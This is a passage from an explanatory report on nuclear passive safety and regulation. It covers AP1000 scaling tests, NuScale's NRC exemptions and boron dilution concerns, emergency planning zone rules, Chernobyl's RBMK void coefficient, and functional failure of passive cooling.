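Since no facility gets every ratio right, engineers also need to know which ones matter. They draw up a phenomena identification and ranking table, which lists the physical processes expected in each phase of an accident and ranks their importance as high, medium or low. The codes must model the high-ranked processes well, and test data must show that they do. The rankings are expert judgements, so a process that the experts underrate might not be tested properly.

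The NRC concluded in its *Final Safety Evaluation Report Related to Certification of the AP600 Standard Design* (NUREG-1512, 1998) that the AP600 tests met the rule. No utility ever built an AP600. The agency had credited the design's passive cooling based entirely on analysis, component tests and scale models.

### Reusing the evidence for a bigger reactor

Westinghouse then enlarged the AP600 into the AP1000 to compete on cost. The AP1000's core produces about 3,400 megawatts of heat, 76% more than the AP600's. The company argued that this was an incremental change, so the existing tests and codes would still be sufficient.

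The NRC mostly agreed. The first three stages of relief valves were identical in the two designs, so their tests applied to both. The makeup tanks were wider and drained faster, but the important ratios stayed close to those already tested. The heat exchanger had 22% more surface, and calculations showed that its tubes would still operate far below the point where steam might blanket them.

The agency's main objection concerned entrainment, in which steam rushing over water picks up droplets. If steam carries too much water out of the reactor through the fourth-stage relief valves, less remains to cover the core. The water also obstructs the steam in the vent pipes, which keeps the pressure up and delays refilling of the reactor by gravity.

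The AP1000 made 76% more steam than the AP600, but the large pipes that carry coolant out of the reactor were still 31 inches wide. The steam would therefore move faster, and entrainment rises steeply with steam speed. The NRC expected entrainment from the pool of water above the core to be at least 1.76 to 5.45 (1.76 cubed) times as great as in the AP600. Entrainment rose from medium importance in the AP600's ranking table to high importance in the AP1000's.

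Westinghouse replied that APEX was adequately scaled for entrainment in the large pipes, with a ratio of 0.69, which is inside the accepted range. The NRC rejected the formula behind that ratio because researchers had derived it from experiments in which the branch pipe was less than a tenth as wide as the main pipe. The AP1000's branch pipes are 18 inches wide, more than half the width of the main pipe. Westinghouse's analysis also found APEX suitable for the early part of the fourth-stage depressurisation, but the NRC's own analysis found it unsuitable.

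For entrainment in the large pipes, NRC staff calculated what would happen if, pessimistically, no water separated from the steam there. The core stayed covered in this calculation, so an accurate model of the process was not essential to safety. Westinghouse confirmed the finding with its own codes. For entrainment in the pool above the core, the NRC wanted new data or a proper justification of the existing models.

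Oregon State University rebuilt APEX in 2002 to represent the AP1000. It raised the heater power by 67%, enlarged the makeup tanks by 25%, increased the flow area of the fourth-stage valves by 76% and redesigned the space above the core. Tests began in 2003 and focused on a complete break in one of the two pipes that deliver emergency water, because this accident seemed most likely to uncover the core.

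One assessment, *Evaluation of the Scaling of the APEX-1000 Test Facility to AP1000*, compared the results with Westinghouse's simulations of the full-size plant and concluded that the facility was well scaled and the code was applicable. The NRC, however, reported that the new data had exposed deficiencies in the code for small breaks, and that the design had needed further calculations to make up for them. An NRC report also describes eight tests that the agency ran itself in the rebuilt facility, simulating accidents beyond those the plant was required to withstand. In most of these tests, several passive systems failed at once and the core still did not heat up.

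Westinghouse avoided repeating most of a large test programme by reusing the old evidence. But it had to show for each process that the bigger reactor stayed within the conditions already tested. The one serious gap came from a change in size, not from a new kind of equipment.

### Tests left for the first plants

Some testing could wait until plants were built. The AP1000's design documents specified certain tests for the first plant only, and others for each of the first three, in addition to the start-up checks that every plant must pass.

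At the first plant, the operator had to run the heat exchanger and measure how the storage tank warmed up, which addressed some of the issues the staff had raised in 1996. It also had to show that water would circulate through the reactor with the main pumps off. At each of the first three plants, the operator had to let hot water circulate through the full-size makeup tanks, then drain them, and depressurize the reactor through the relief valves.

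These tests check the equipment at full size, which no laboratory had done for the whole system. They do not reproduce a serious accident, such as a break in a main pipe, so the codes are still needed to predict how the plant would respond to one. The first AP1000s began operating in China in 2018. The Chinese, Indian and American regulators support MDEP's *Technical Report on Hot Functional and Startup Testing Lessons Learnt* (2021).

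### Keeping an eye on the pumps

The AP1000 still has pumps and diesel generators, which operators use first when something goes wrong. If this active equipment fails, the passive systems take over. Because the safety analysis does not depend on the active equipment, Westinghouse could class it as "non-safety-related", which exempts it from many of the NRC's strictest requirements.

This worried the NRC's staff, because the passive systems had little operating history and the small forces made their performance uncertain. If they worked less well than predicted, the plant would need its pumps after all. The staff proposed a compromise to the Commissioners in a 1994 paper, SECY-94-084, and revised it in SECY-95-132 the following year. They called it the "regulatory treatment of non-safety systems". Under this policy, active equipment gets some regulatory oversight if the plant relies on it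 for any of these purposes:

- coping with a failure of the automatic shutdown system or a complete loss of alternating-current power
- keeping the plant safe after the first 72 hours, or after an earthquake
- meeting the NRC's numerical safety goals
- protecting the containment in a severe accident
- preventing harmful interactions between active and passive systems.

To check the design against the numerical goals, the designer estimates the risk with the passive systems alone. The estimated chance of core damage must be below one in 10,000 a year, and the chance of a large release of radioactivity below one in a million. Suppose the yearly chance of core damage is one in 5,000 with the passive systems alone, and adding a pump and its generator reduces it to one in 20,000. The plant needs the pump and generator to meet the goal, so both come under oversight.

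The oversight is lighter than for safety equipment. For the AP1000 it includes "short-term availability controls", which say when certain equipment should be ready for use and what staff should do if it isn't. Unlike the limits on safety equipment, they do not force the plant to shut down. The NRC thus gave the passive systems enough credit to relax its rules for the pumps, but not enough to ignore the pumps altogether. (It later gave another passive design, NuScale's, further kinds of relief.)

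### Tests on whole reactors

Engineers have tested several complete reactors by taking away their cooling, including Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) in the United States and HTR-PM in China. Neither of these two was tested as part of an application under the NRC's rule, but the results resemble what a prototype could show.

EBR-II was a small government reactor in Idaho that produced 62.5 megawatts of heat and was cooled by liquid sodium. On 3 April 1986, after two years of milder tests, engineers disabled the automatic shutdown that the planned fault would have triggered, then switched off the main coolant pumps while the reactor was at full power. The temperature of the sodium leaving the core rose from about 470°C to about 700°C. As the core heated up, it expanded, more neutrons escaped, and the nuclear reaction died down. The temperature then fell, and natural circulation carried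 away the remaining heat. Later that day, the engineers restarted the reactor and cut off the normal removal of heat from the sodium. The reaction died down again, without damage to the fuel.

The result depended on features that other reactors lack, including metal fuel, which conducts heat well, and a large pool of sodium, which warms slowly. EBR-II was also small. A smaller share of the neutrons escapes from a bigger core, so a designer could not assume that expansion would have the same effect in one. The results are still valuable for checking the computer codes that predict this effect.

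HTR-PM, a power station at Shidao Bay in eastern China, has two reactors cooled by helium. Their fuel, tiny coated particles embedded in graphite balls, can withstand much higher temperatures than the fuel in a water-cooled reactor. On 13 August and 1 September 2023, operators cut the power to the cooling equipment of one reactor and then the other, while each was producing 200 megawatts of heat. With no emergency cooling system running, heat passed through the graphite and the reactor vessel to the surroundings, and the temperatures settled within about 35 hours.

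HTR-PM is a commercial-scale plant, so its tests are stronger evidence than EBR-II's that passive cooling works at that size. But each reactor is designed to run at 250 megawatts, and decay heat rises with the power a reactor has been running at. After a long run at full power, each would have about a quarter more heat to lose than it did in a comparable test at 200 megawatts. Showing that it would still stay cool enough requires either another test or a computer model checked against the first two tests.

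## What relief from other rules did passive design earn?

Passive cooling let Westinghouse build the AP1000's pumps and diesel generators to a lower standard. NuScale Power, a company in Oregon, asked for much more relief, arguing that its small reactor needed no safety-grade electricity, fewer operators than the rules required, and perhaps no evacuation plan beyond the site boundary. The NRC granted all 17 exemptions the company requested, but when it certified the design in January 2023, it left three questions for whoever applies to build a plant.

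### A reactor in a pool

One NuScale module produces 160 megawatts of heat and 50 megawatts of electricity, according to the NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023). The core, the pressuriser and two coiled steam generators share a single steel vessel, which sits inside a close-fitting steel containment. Up to 12 modules sit partly submerged in one pool below ground level. The coolant circulates without pumps. Water heated by the core rises through a central chimney (the riser), gives up its heat to the steam generators, and sinks through the ring-shaped gap around the chimney (the downcomer).

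A conventional reactor needs wide pipes to carry coolant to its steam generators, and its designers must plan for one of those pipes breaking. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the NRC, points out in its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020) that NuScale's design has no such pipes. This part of the design is inherently safe in the strict sense because it removes the possibility of such a break.

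Decay heat remains, and the design handles it passively. If the plant loses power, control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. Natural circulation then carries heat from the steam generators to the pool. If the reactor also loses coolant, emergency cooling takes over:

1. Five valves open, either on a signal or because their electric power has failed. Three are vents at the top of the reactor vessel, and two are recirculation valves lower down.
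2. Steam escapes through the vents and condenses on the containment wall, which the pool keeps cold.
3. The water collects in the containment and flows back to the core through the recirculation valves.

One vent and one recirculation valve are enough for cooling. A power cut helps start the cooling, whereas it would stop the pumps in an older plant. But the valves still have to move, and the committee named their failure as one of the most important contributors to the plant's risk.

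### Equipment with nothing to do

A plant can be exempted from a rule if it achieves the rule's purpose without following it. NuScale used this argument for electric power. The NRC's General Design Criterion 17 requires on-site and grid power supplies that can keep the core cooled and the fuel within its limits, so most plants have diesel generators and batteries built to a safety grade called Class 1E. NuScale showed that none of its safety systems needs electricity. The NRC concluded that the plant would meet the criterion's purpose with ordinary power supplies, subject to conditions on the supporting analysis. The committee noted that NuScale's would be the first licensed plant without Class 1E power.

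NuScale also received several smaller exemptions because of the same design, including from the usual requirements for backup power to pressuriser heaters and for a system that tops up the coolant after a small leak. Its emergency cooling needs no outside water, because coolant that leaks into the containment flows back.

Operators normally have to pressurise the whole containment from time to time and measure how much it leaks, but NuScale did not design its containment for this test. Its containment is a steel pressure vessel whose entire surface inspectors can reach, inside and out. The NRC accepted this access as a substitute, together with a factory test in which the manufacturer would fill the vessel with water at design pressure and check for visible leaks, and leak tests of the valves and openings at each refuelling. This relief owes more to the vessel's small size than to passive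 cooling, because nobody could inspect every part of a large concrete building in the same way.

NuScale also wanted six licensed operators to run all 12 modules from one control room. The NRC's staffing table stops at two reactors per control room, and another clause requires a licensed operator at the controls of each fuelled reactor, so 12 modules would need 12 operators. NuScale supported its proposal with trials in a control-room simulator. The NRC found the proposed staffing acceptable and wrote it into the certification rule, so a future owner won't need a separate exemption. However, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reported that NuScale's own risk assessment still included two important human actions, adding water to the reactor vessel and flooding the containment.

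### A reactor that might restart

The exemption from Criterion 27 is harder to defend on these grounds. The criterion requires systems that can reliably control the nuclear reaction in an accident, with a margin in case a control rod sticks. NuScale found that late in a fuel cycle, its reactor could restart a day or two after shutdown if the most effective rod failed to drop.

Three conditions have to coincide with the stuck rod. The coolant contains little boron, which absorbs neutrons, because operators reduce its concentration as the fuel burns. The core has cooled, and cold water promotes the reaction. The xenon left over from fission, which also absorbs neutrons, has had time to decay.

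NuScale argued that the restart would produce little power. The NRC checked the analysis and agreed that power would stay below 10% of full power, low enough for the passive cooling to handle and for the fuel to stay within its limits. The committee estimated that it would reach no more than 2%, and thought operators would have ample time to insert the rod or add boron.

This seems a sensible judgement about risk, but the relief has a different basis from the relief on generators. The design did not need the generators for safety, so leaving out safety-grade versions removed little protection. Here the plant fails to stay shut down, and the NRC accepted the failure because its calculated consequences were small. Some committee members thought NuScale should have strengthened the design instead, though NuScale had told the NRC in 2020 that adding a safety system for boron would not make the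 design safer. All the members agreed that the exemption should not become a precedent.

The NRC also relaxed an assumption about the emergency cooling valves. Each has a block valve that holds it shut while the reactor is at high pressure, since opening too early could damage the fuel. Safety analysts normally assume that any one active component can fail. In 2019 the Commissioners, citing the agency's numerical safety goals, told their staff not to assume that a block valve would fail to close. The relief therefore applied to an active part of a system that NuScale called passive. NuScale had already modified the valves in response to tests.

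### Where the boron goes

The most serious dispute was over a side effect of the passive cooling. When borated water boils in the core, most of the boron stays behind, and the steam condenses into almost pure water that collects in the containment and the downcomer. The core has plenty of boron as long as that water stays there. If a large amount of it enters the core quickly, the chain reaction could restart with a surge of power.

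In its early analysis, NuScale dismissed this, arguing that nothing could push much diluted water into the core. The NRC replied that water from the containment could enter through the recirculation valves.

NuScale then added holes to the riser so that borated water would mix with the water in the downcomer, and changed the settings that trigger emergency cooling. The changes work until the emergency valves open. The water level then drops below the holes, and within a few hours the downcomer could hold too little boron to prevent a restart.

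*Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module* (March-Leuba, 2020) describes how an operator trying to help could then cause the accident. If the operator adds water to bring the plant back to normal, the level rises until water spills over the top of the riser, which restores natural circulation. The renewed flow could sweep pockets of boron-poor water from around the steam generators into the core before they mix. March-Leuba, who chaired the committee's subcommittee on accident analysis, knew of no full analysis of most such scenarios. He thought the analysis could reasonably wait until the rest of the plant was designed, but that no licence should be issued before then.

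In June 2020, the advisory committee had already received NuScale's design changes, but it told the NRC that it could not reach a final conclusion on the design's safety until it was satisfied about the danger of a restart. Scientific American's *First U.S. Small Nuclear Reactor Design Is Approved* reports that NRC engineer Shanlai Lu warned of possible fuel failure in July 2020. *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation*, a dissent in the NRC's files, called the design changes inadequate. The committee still recommended approval in July, but asked for recovery procedures with a stronger technical basis and for a new risk assessment that included boron dilution.

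Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, said the finding cast doubt on one of the reactor's main selling points, that it could shut down passively without operators. NuScale replied in Greentech Media's *NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project* that the concern came from an extremely conservative analysis of highly improbable events. When Lyman's organisation raised the matter during the rulemaking, the NRC (2022) answered that its own studies had found that boron dilution was unlikely to damage the core and did not contribute significantly to risk.

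These replies make a core-damaging accident look unlikely, but they don't fully answer March-Leuba. The claim that nobody needs to act covers only the time until the plant is cool and stable. People eventually have to bring it back to a normal state, but they can't measure where the boron is, and nobody had yet written the procedures they would follow.

### What the certificate left out

NuScale's steam generators raised a separate problem because water boils inside their tubes, not around the outside as in most pressurised water reactors. The flow inside the tubes can become unstable and surge back and forth, an effect called density wave oscillation. NuScale put a flow restrictor at the inlet of each tube to prevent this.

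NuScale's claims for the restrictors weakened with each revision. It first wrote, in effect, that they "precluded" the oscillations, then that they reduced them "to acceptable limits", and finally that they reduced "the potential for" them. It had tested the restrictors only with steady forward flow, and it had not validated its computer code for the oscillations. The NRC reasoned that oscillations might break a restrictor, and that the damage could spread to several tubes and interfere with natural circulation and both passive cooling systems. The agency therefore left the issue out of the certificate, and an applicant for a plant must solve it. Some members of the advisory committee wanted NuScale to solve it before getting any approval.

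The other two omissions were narrower. The NRC lacked details of the radiation shielding around some large pipe openings, and could not tell how much a system for monitoring explosive gases would leak after an accident.

The modular layout also added a hazard that most plants don't have, because a crane carries an entire reactor module across the pool at each refuelling. The Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out that dropping a module during refuelling had the highest estimated frequency of core damage of any accident starting inside the plant, about once in a million years for a 12-module plant. The NRC replied that the crane met the standard for surviving any single failure. It attributed most of the remaining risk to human error and faulty instruments, and left two possible improvements for a future applicant to study.

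### From ten miles to the fence

NuScale's passive design also helped it seek a smaller emergency planning zone, the area in which authorities prepare to evacuate or shelter people. In the United States, this zone usually extends about ten miles from a reactor. A second zone, where authorities prepare to keep people from consuming contaminated food and water, extends about 50 miles.

The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) traces the distances to a 1978 study by a joint task force of the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency. The task force considered a range of accidents and asked how far away people might receive enough radiation to justify protecting them. The NRC adopted the distances in 1980 but allowed exceptions for gas-cooled and very small reactors. Three small reactors had five-mile zones.

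The newer approach starts from the dose and works out the distance. The usual threshold is 1 rem (10 millisieverts) over the 96 hours after a release begins. Suppose that an accident at a large reactor would give someone one mile away 32 rem, and that the dose falls with distance raised to the power 1.5. At distance *r* in miles, the dose is

32 ÷ *r*^1.5 rem.

The dose is 4 rem at four miles and about 1 rem at ten miles, so the boundary is at ten miles. If a small reactor releases 1/125 as much, the dose is 0.26 rem at one mile and reaches 1 rem at 0.4 miles. With a fence half a mile from the reactor, the zone would stay on the company's land. But if the release were twice as large as the designer estimated, the boundary would move to 0.64 miles, outside the fence.

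A real analysis covers many accidents and weather conditions and accounts for how likely each accident is. Its result therefore depends heavily on which accidents the applicant excludes as too unlikely.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, tried this approach at Clinch River, Tennessee. In 2016 it applied for an early site permit, which settles questions about a site before a company commits to building there. The NRC's *Issued Early Site Permit* says the application covered small reactors of up to 800 megawatts in total, and that TVA had not yet chosen a design. TVA submitted two emergency plans, one for a zone that ended at the site boundary and one for a two-mile zone. The NRC approved the permit in December 2019, with methods of analysis that could justify a smaller zone, as Oak Ridge Today's *NRC will issue early site permit for TVA Clinch River site*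 (2019) reported. Industry and advocacy groups, including the U.S. Nuclear Industry Council, ClearPath and Third Way, had called TVA's approach an important precedent. The precedent was limited because the final size of the zone would be decided in a later licence, as slides from TVA (2019) show.

NuScale had submitted its own method in 2015. The advisory committee agreed with the NRC staff's approval of the method in October 2022, according to Nuclear News' *ACRS backs NuScale's smaller, PRA-informed emergency planning zone* (2022). The approval covers only NuScale's design and doesn't set a distance. A plant's zone would depend on local conditions, including the risk of earthquakes.

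### The 2023 emergency planning rule

In November 2023 the NRC turned the approach into a general option, section 50.160 of its regulations. It is open to reactors of up to 1,000 megawatts of heat per module and to designs that don't use ordinary water as coolant. One stated aim was to credit the safety of passive systems. An applicant needs a planning zone only where two conditions both hold:

- The projected dose exceeds 1 rem over 96 hours, considering the likelihood and timing of accidents, the amount released and the weather.
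- People need prompt protection that authorities have planned in advance.

The applicant may therefore not need a zone, even if the dose from an accident would be high, as long as authorities would have enough time to decide what to do after the accident began. The NRC mentions ten hours as a period it found reasonable in an earlier rule on low-power testing. The applicant has to prove there is enough time, because the NRC otherwise assumes that prompt protection is necessary.

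If a plant's emergency planning zone ends at the site boundary, the NRC doesn't require offsite radiological plans, an evacuation time study or offsite drills. The plant must still train its staff, monitor releases and advise local authorities on protecting the public.

Lyman (2023), in *NRC's Risky Rule Change Ignores History*, called the decision reckless. He noted that the Federal Emergency Management Agency had also expressed concerns, and argued that planning costs relatively little. Some say the evacuation after the Fukushima accident did more harm than the radiation, and he replied that the remedy was better planning. The NRC answers that state and local authorities already have general emergency plans that they could use for a reactor accident.

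Lyman's objection is strongest where the accident analysis is uncertain. An evacuation plan is useful partly because designers may have missed something, but the new rule uses the designers' own analysis to decide how far the plan must extend. In NuScale's case, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards said in 2020 that nobody could yet validate the low risk estimates with confidence.

A better argument for a smaller zone is that the reactor is small. A 160-megawatt core holds roughly a twentieth as much radioactive material as the AP1000's, even if every valve fails. But 12 modules together produce 1,920 megawatts, more than half the AP1000's output, so the argument also requires evidence that an accident in one module would not spread to the others.

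### A larger module and newer rules

NuScale's project with its first planned American customer, a group of Utah power companies, ended in 2023. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Small Nuclear Reactor Contract Fails, Signaling Larger Issues* argued that late doubts about emergency cooling had undermined the company's case for regulatory relief. By then NuScale had moved to a larger module. IEER (2023), a skeptical research institute, traced repeated increases in the module's output from the 45 megawatts of electricity the company once planned.

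In May 2025 the NRC approved a larger version of NuScale's reactor, for plants of six modules that each produce 77 megawatts of electricity. Each module makes 250 megawatts of heat, 56% more than the certified design, so NuScale needed a new safety review. The new design also stores boron oxide inside the containment, where condensing water dissolves it and carries boron back towards the core. NuScale had argued in 2020 that adding a passive source of boron like this would not make its reactor safer. The 2025 decision was a standard design approval, which protects a design less than a certification does if someone challenges it during licensing.

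The NRC's Part 53 framework for advanced reactors, completed in 2026, extends the argument about staffing. In the version proposed in 2024, a plant that needed no human action to limit an accident could train and qualify its own operators under a general licence, without an NRC licence for each person.

A May 2025 executive order went further and told the NRC to overhaul its regulations, with final rules due by November 2026. It called for fixed deadlines for licensing decisions and a faster route for designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense had already tested, where the NRC would review only the risks that earlier tests and reviews had not addressed. This could reward developers for testing a whole reactor, as engineers did at EBR-II. The NRC would still have to decide how closely a commercial plant matched the one tested, because designs can change. The power output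 of NuScale's module, for example, rose by more than half between its first and second approvals.

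## How can an inherent or passive feature fail?

NuScale's module changed between its two approvals because the company redesigned it. A reactor can also lose a safety property because of how people run it, even if its design stays the same. The clearest case is Unit 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, which exploded on 26 April 1986. It was an RBMK, a Soviet design that uses graphite to slow its neutrons and boiling water to carry away heat. According to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*, no other power reactor combines the two.

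### How steam can raise a reactor's power

In a chain reaction, each fission releases neutrons, and some of them cause further fissions. If 1,000 fissions lead to 1,000 more, the power stays steady. Reactivity measures how far the reaction is from this balance. If each generation has *k* times as many fissions as the one before, the reactivity is (*k* − 1) ÷ *k*. The power rises when this number is positive and falls when it is negative.

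How fast the power rises depends on a small group of late neutrons. In an RBMK, about 0.5% of neutrons, a fraction written as β (beta), appear some seconds after the fission that led to them. While reactivity is below β, the reaction needs these late neutrons to grow, so control rods have time to respond. Above β, the reaction grows even without the late neutrons, and the power can multiply many times within a second.

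The void coefficient is the change in reactivity when another 1% of the coolant's volume turns to steam bubbles, which engineers call "voids". In most water-cooled reactors it is negative. The water also slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons cause fission more readily, so the reaction weakens when the water boils away.

In an RBMK reactor, the graphite slows neutrons more than the water does, and it stays in place when the water boils. The water mainly absorbs neutrons, as the European Nuclear Society's *neutron kinetics* explains, so replacing it with steam leaves more neutrons to cause fission. A rise in power therefore produces more steam, which can raise the power further.

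A second effect works against this one. As uranium fuel gets hotter, it captures more neutrons without fission, which lowers reactivity. The power coefficient combines these effects. If it is negative, the reactor tends to correct a small rise in power by itself.

### The same design in different states

The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, shows how much the RBMK's void coefficient could change. With fresh fuel it was about −0.00013 for each percentage point of steam, but it rose to between +0.00020 and +0.00025 once a plant had settled into routine refuelling.

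The change came from burning the fuel. Fresh fuel is very reactive, so operators started with about 240 fixed absorbers to hold the reaction down and removed them as the fuel aged. With fewer absorbers, the water accounted for a larger share of the neutrons absorbed, so losing it sped up the reaction more. Movable control rods had a similar effect. *The Physical Basis for the Void Reactivity Effect* (Chan and Dastur, 1989) investigated this effect by separating changes in neutron absorption from changes in neutron slowing. By April 1986, Unit 4 had one fixed absorber left, and three-quarters of its fuel assemblies dated from the first load.

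INSAG-7 also gives the effect of losing all the water:

| State of the core | Reactivity added if all the water turned to steam |
|---|---|
| Fresh fuel | −2β |
| Routine refuelling, before the accident | +4β to +5β |
| After the first refits | About +1β |

The European Nuclear Society reports that steam in Unit 4's channels jumped from a few per cent to about 50%. Taking this as a rise of 45 percentage points, and using the lower coefficient for routine refuelling, the added reactivity is

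45 × 0.00020 = 0.009, or 1.8β.

That is well above the level at which the reaction can grow without the late neutrons. The estimate is rough because nobody knows the exact coefficient at that moment. The withdrawn control rods raised the coefficient, but much of the power came from the less burnt fuel near the top and bottom of the core, which may have lowered it.

The power level mattered too, because the first steam to form adds the most to steam's share of the coolant's volume. At an RBMK's pressure, steam fills about 20 times the volume of the same mass of water. If the coolant is all water and extra power turns 1% of its mass into steam, that steam fills about 17% of the volume. If 14% of the mass is already steam, turning another 1% into steam raises the share only from about 76.5% to 77.9%.

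With a void coefficient of 0.00020, the extra steam adds reactivity of about 0.0034 when the coolant starts as water and 0.0003 when it already contains plenty of steam. If the same extra power also warms the fuel by 40°C, the fuel coefficient in INSAG-7 implies that reactivity falls by about 0.0005. The net change is then +0.0029 in the first case and −0.0002 in the second. This simple calculation leaves out a lot, but it shows how a core could amplify a rise in power in one state and correct it in another.

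The IAEA says the RBMK's power coefficient was negative in normal operation and positive at the time of the accident, but does not say at what power the sign changed. A Soviet commission, whose 1991 report INSAG-7 reprints, found no calculations or measurements of the coefficients below half power. Even above half power, measurements with burnt fuel had given a slightly positive power coefficient. The boundary between stable and unstable operation depended on the fuel, the absorbers and the control rods as well as the power.

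### Credit for a property the core didn't have

The RBMK's designers calculated that if a large pipe broke and the core lost its water, reactivity would rise to +2β and then become negative as the last of the water disappeared. They expected the reactor to shut itself down, so they did not examine how to shut it down after a leak.

This was credit in the stronger sense, since a supposed property of the core took the place of an analysis of the shutdown system. Later calculations, starting in 1980, found that the core did not have this property and that reactivity would rise to about +5β and stay positive.

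The designers had reason to doubt their figures well before the accident. Staff had measured the coefficients at working RBMKs since 1973. At Chernobyl's first unit, the void coefficient went from slightly negative with 215 fixed absorbers to strongly positive with 39. Soviet rules said it was desirable for the power coefficient not to be positive in any operating condition and required explicit proof of safety if it was, but the commission found no such proof.

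### Shutdown rods that added reactivity

On the night of the accident, staff were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps while it slowed down after a power cut. The grid controller had asked them to postpone the test, so the reactor had spent hours at half power. As they lowered the power further, it fell unexpectedly to about 30 megawatts of heat, from a full power of 3,200. Xenon was building up and absorbing neutrons, so the operators had to withdraw control rods to raise the power again. They settled at 200 megawatts instead of the 700 in the test plan, which no rule then prohibited.

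The rods still in the core were equivalent to about eight fully inserted ones, and the minimum was 15. The operators probably didn't know this, because the computer that calculated the number was 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. They also thought the minimum was for evening out the power across the core, and nobody had told them that it limited the void coefficient.

Extra pumps had meanwhile pushed more water through the core. Nuclear Engineering International describes the resulting state as extremely unstable, with the channels full of water so close to boiling that a small change in temperature or pressure could quickly produce steam.

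The control rods had a further defect. Below its neutron absorber, each rod carried a length of graphite, which kept water out of the space the absorber left when it was raised. With a rod fully raised, the graphite hung in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When the rod came down, the graphite pushed that water out and added reactivity at the bottom of the core, because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. A full insertion took 18 seconds.

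The effect of an emergency shutdown therefore depended on where the rods started. According to calculations made after the accident:

- With the equivalent of about 30 rods in the core, the shutdown system quickly introduced a strong negative reactivity.
- With 15, it removed less than β in the first six seconds.
- With seven, it added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

Thirty-six seconds into the test, an operator pressed the shutdown button, for reasons investigators never established. Three seconds later, alarms showed that the power was too high and rising too fast. Six seconds after that, an alarm indicated a burst fuel channel.

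Experts disagree about what started the surge. The Soviet commission found no rise in power before the operator pressed the button, and blamed the rods for the initial increase. The European Nuclear Society attributes the jump in steam to the slowing pumps and a drop in pressure. The IAEA thinks the rods were probably decisive and that steam contributed to some extent as the flow fell. It also argues that the exact trigger matters little, since a pump failure or a broken channel could have caused much the same accident in that core.

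Engineers had seen the rod effect in late 1983, while starting up Unit 4 and a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. The chief design organisation proposed a limit on how many rods operators could fully withdraw, but the operating instructions never included it. Many people apparently believed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur.

### What the refits changed

Engineers made two main changes to the remaining RBMKs. They put about 80 fixed absorbers back into each core, and they modified the control rods so that they left no column of water beneath them and took 12 seconds to insert instead of 18. Afanasieva, Burlakov and colleagues (1993) describe both changes and the measurements made afterwards.

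Operators also had to keep more rods in the core, normally the equivalent of 43 to 48, and shut the reactor down if the number fell to 30. They were no longer allowed to run it steadily below 700 megawatts. A separate emergency system with 24 fast rods could remove more than 2β of reactivity in under 2.5 seconds.

With the absorbers and extra rods in place, losing all the water would add about 1β. If the effect is roughly proportional, the earlier rise of 45 percentage points would add 0.45β instead of 1.8β. The reaction would still speed up, but slowly enough for the new emergency rods to stop it.

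The plants also raised the share of fissile uranium in their fuel from 2% to 2.4%, to make up for the neutrons lost to the absorbers and to reduce the void coefficient further. The IAEA warned that the coefficient would rise again if operators used the richer fuel to run each load for longer, because the fuel would be more heavily burnt.

Neither the old void coefficient nor the new one meets the IAEA's definition of inherent safety, which requires the design to eliminate the hazard whatever happens to the plant. The void coefficient results from the core's materials and layout, but it can still change or be unsafe.

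### When nothing breaks

A passive system can fail even when none of its parts break. In a reactor, for example, every valve might open and every pipe hold, but the natural flow of coolant might be too weak to cool the core. Engineers call this functional failure.

Suppose water circulates round a loop 10 metres tall, and weighs 950 kilograms per cubic metre on the cool side and 900 on the hot side. The difference in weight pushes the water round with a pressure of about one-twentieth of an atmosphere. A pocket of gas half a metre tall at the top of the cool side would cancel about 95% of that pressure.

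Natural circulation corrects itself to some extent. If the flow slows, the water picks up more heat on each pass, which increases the difference in weight between hot and cold water that drives the flow. In a simple loop with steady heating, doubling the resistance of the pipes reduces the flow by only about a fifth. But this doesn't help much if gas blocks the loop, or if hot water settles in a layer where the designer expected it to mix. A passive system can also cause another problem even when it cools the core as intended, as with the boron in NuScale's design.

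A system can be labelled "passive" even if its flow is too weak, because the IAEA chose its definitions so that an expert could apply them without a calculation.

A European research project of the early 2000s, Reliability Methods for Passive Safety Functions (RMPS), developed one way to estimate the chance of functional failure:

1. Analysts choose an accident and define failure, for example as fuel cladding above a certain temperature.
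2. They list the quantities that affect the flow, such as pipe resistance, heat losses and trapped gas, and identify the most important.
3. They give each of these a probability distribution, based on data where possible and otherwise on expert judgement.
4. They draw many random combinations of values and use a computer model to predict what the system does in each.
5. The share of runs that end in failure is the estimated probability, which they can add to the plant's risk assessment alongside the chance of a stuck valve.

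The chance that the flow will be too weak depends heavily on how uncertain the flow is. Suppose a core needs a flow of 70 units and the designer expects 100. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 units, the flow will be too weak about once in 740 demands. If the standard deviation is 15 units, that rises to about once in 44. For a pumped system with a standard deviation of 5, the chance is around one in a billion, so the main worry is that the pump won't start.

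The third step is the method's weak point. For a new system, there may be little data to show whether the standard deviation is 10 or 15, and choosing between them changes the answer 17-fold. The computer model can also be wrong in ways that sampling cannot reveal.

### Stating the operating envelope

A claim about an inherent or passive feature needs an operating envelope, the range of conditions in which someone has shown that the claim holds. For the RBMK reactor, the claim that a rise in power would correct itself needed limits on at least the power level, fuel age, number of absorbers, rod position and temperature of the incoming water.

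These limits have to cover combinations of conditions. Operators had often run RBMKs at low power during start-up, when the core contained no xenon and was much easier to control, but they had little or no experience of low power in a core with a lot of unevenly distributed xenon. Start-up tests on fresh fuel would also have found a negative void coefficient, supporting the wrong conclusion about the same reactor two years later. A property that changes as the plant ages has to be remeasured throughout the plant's life.

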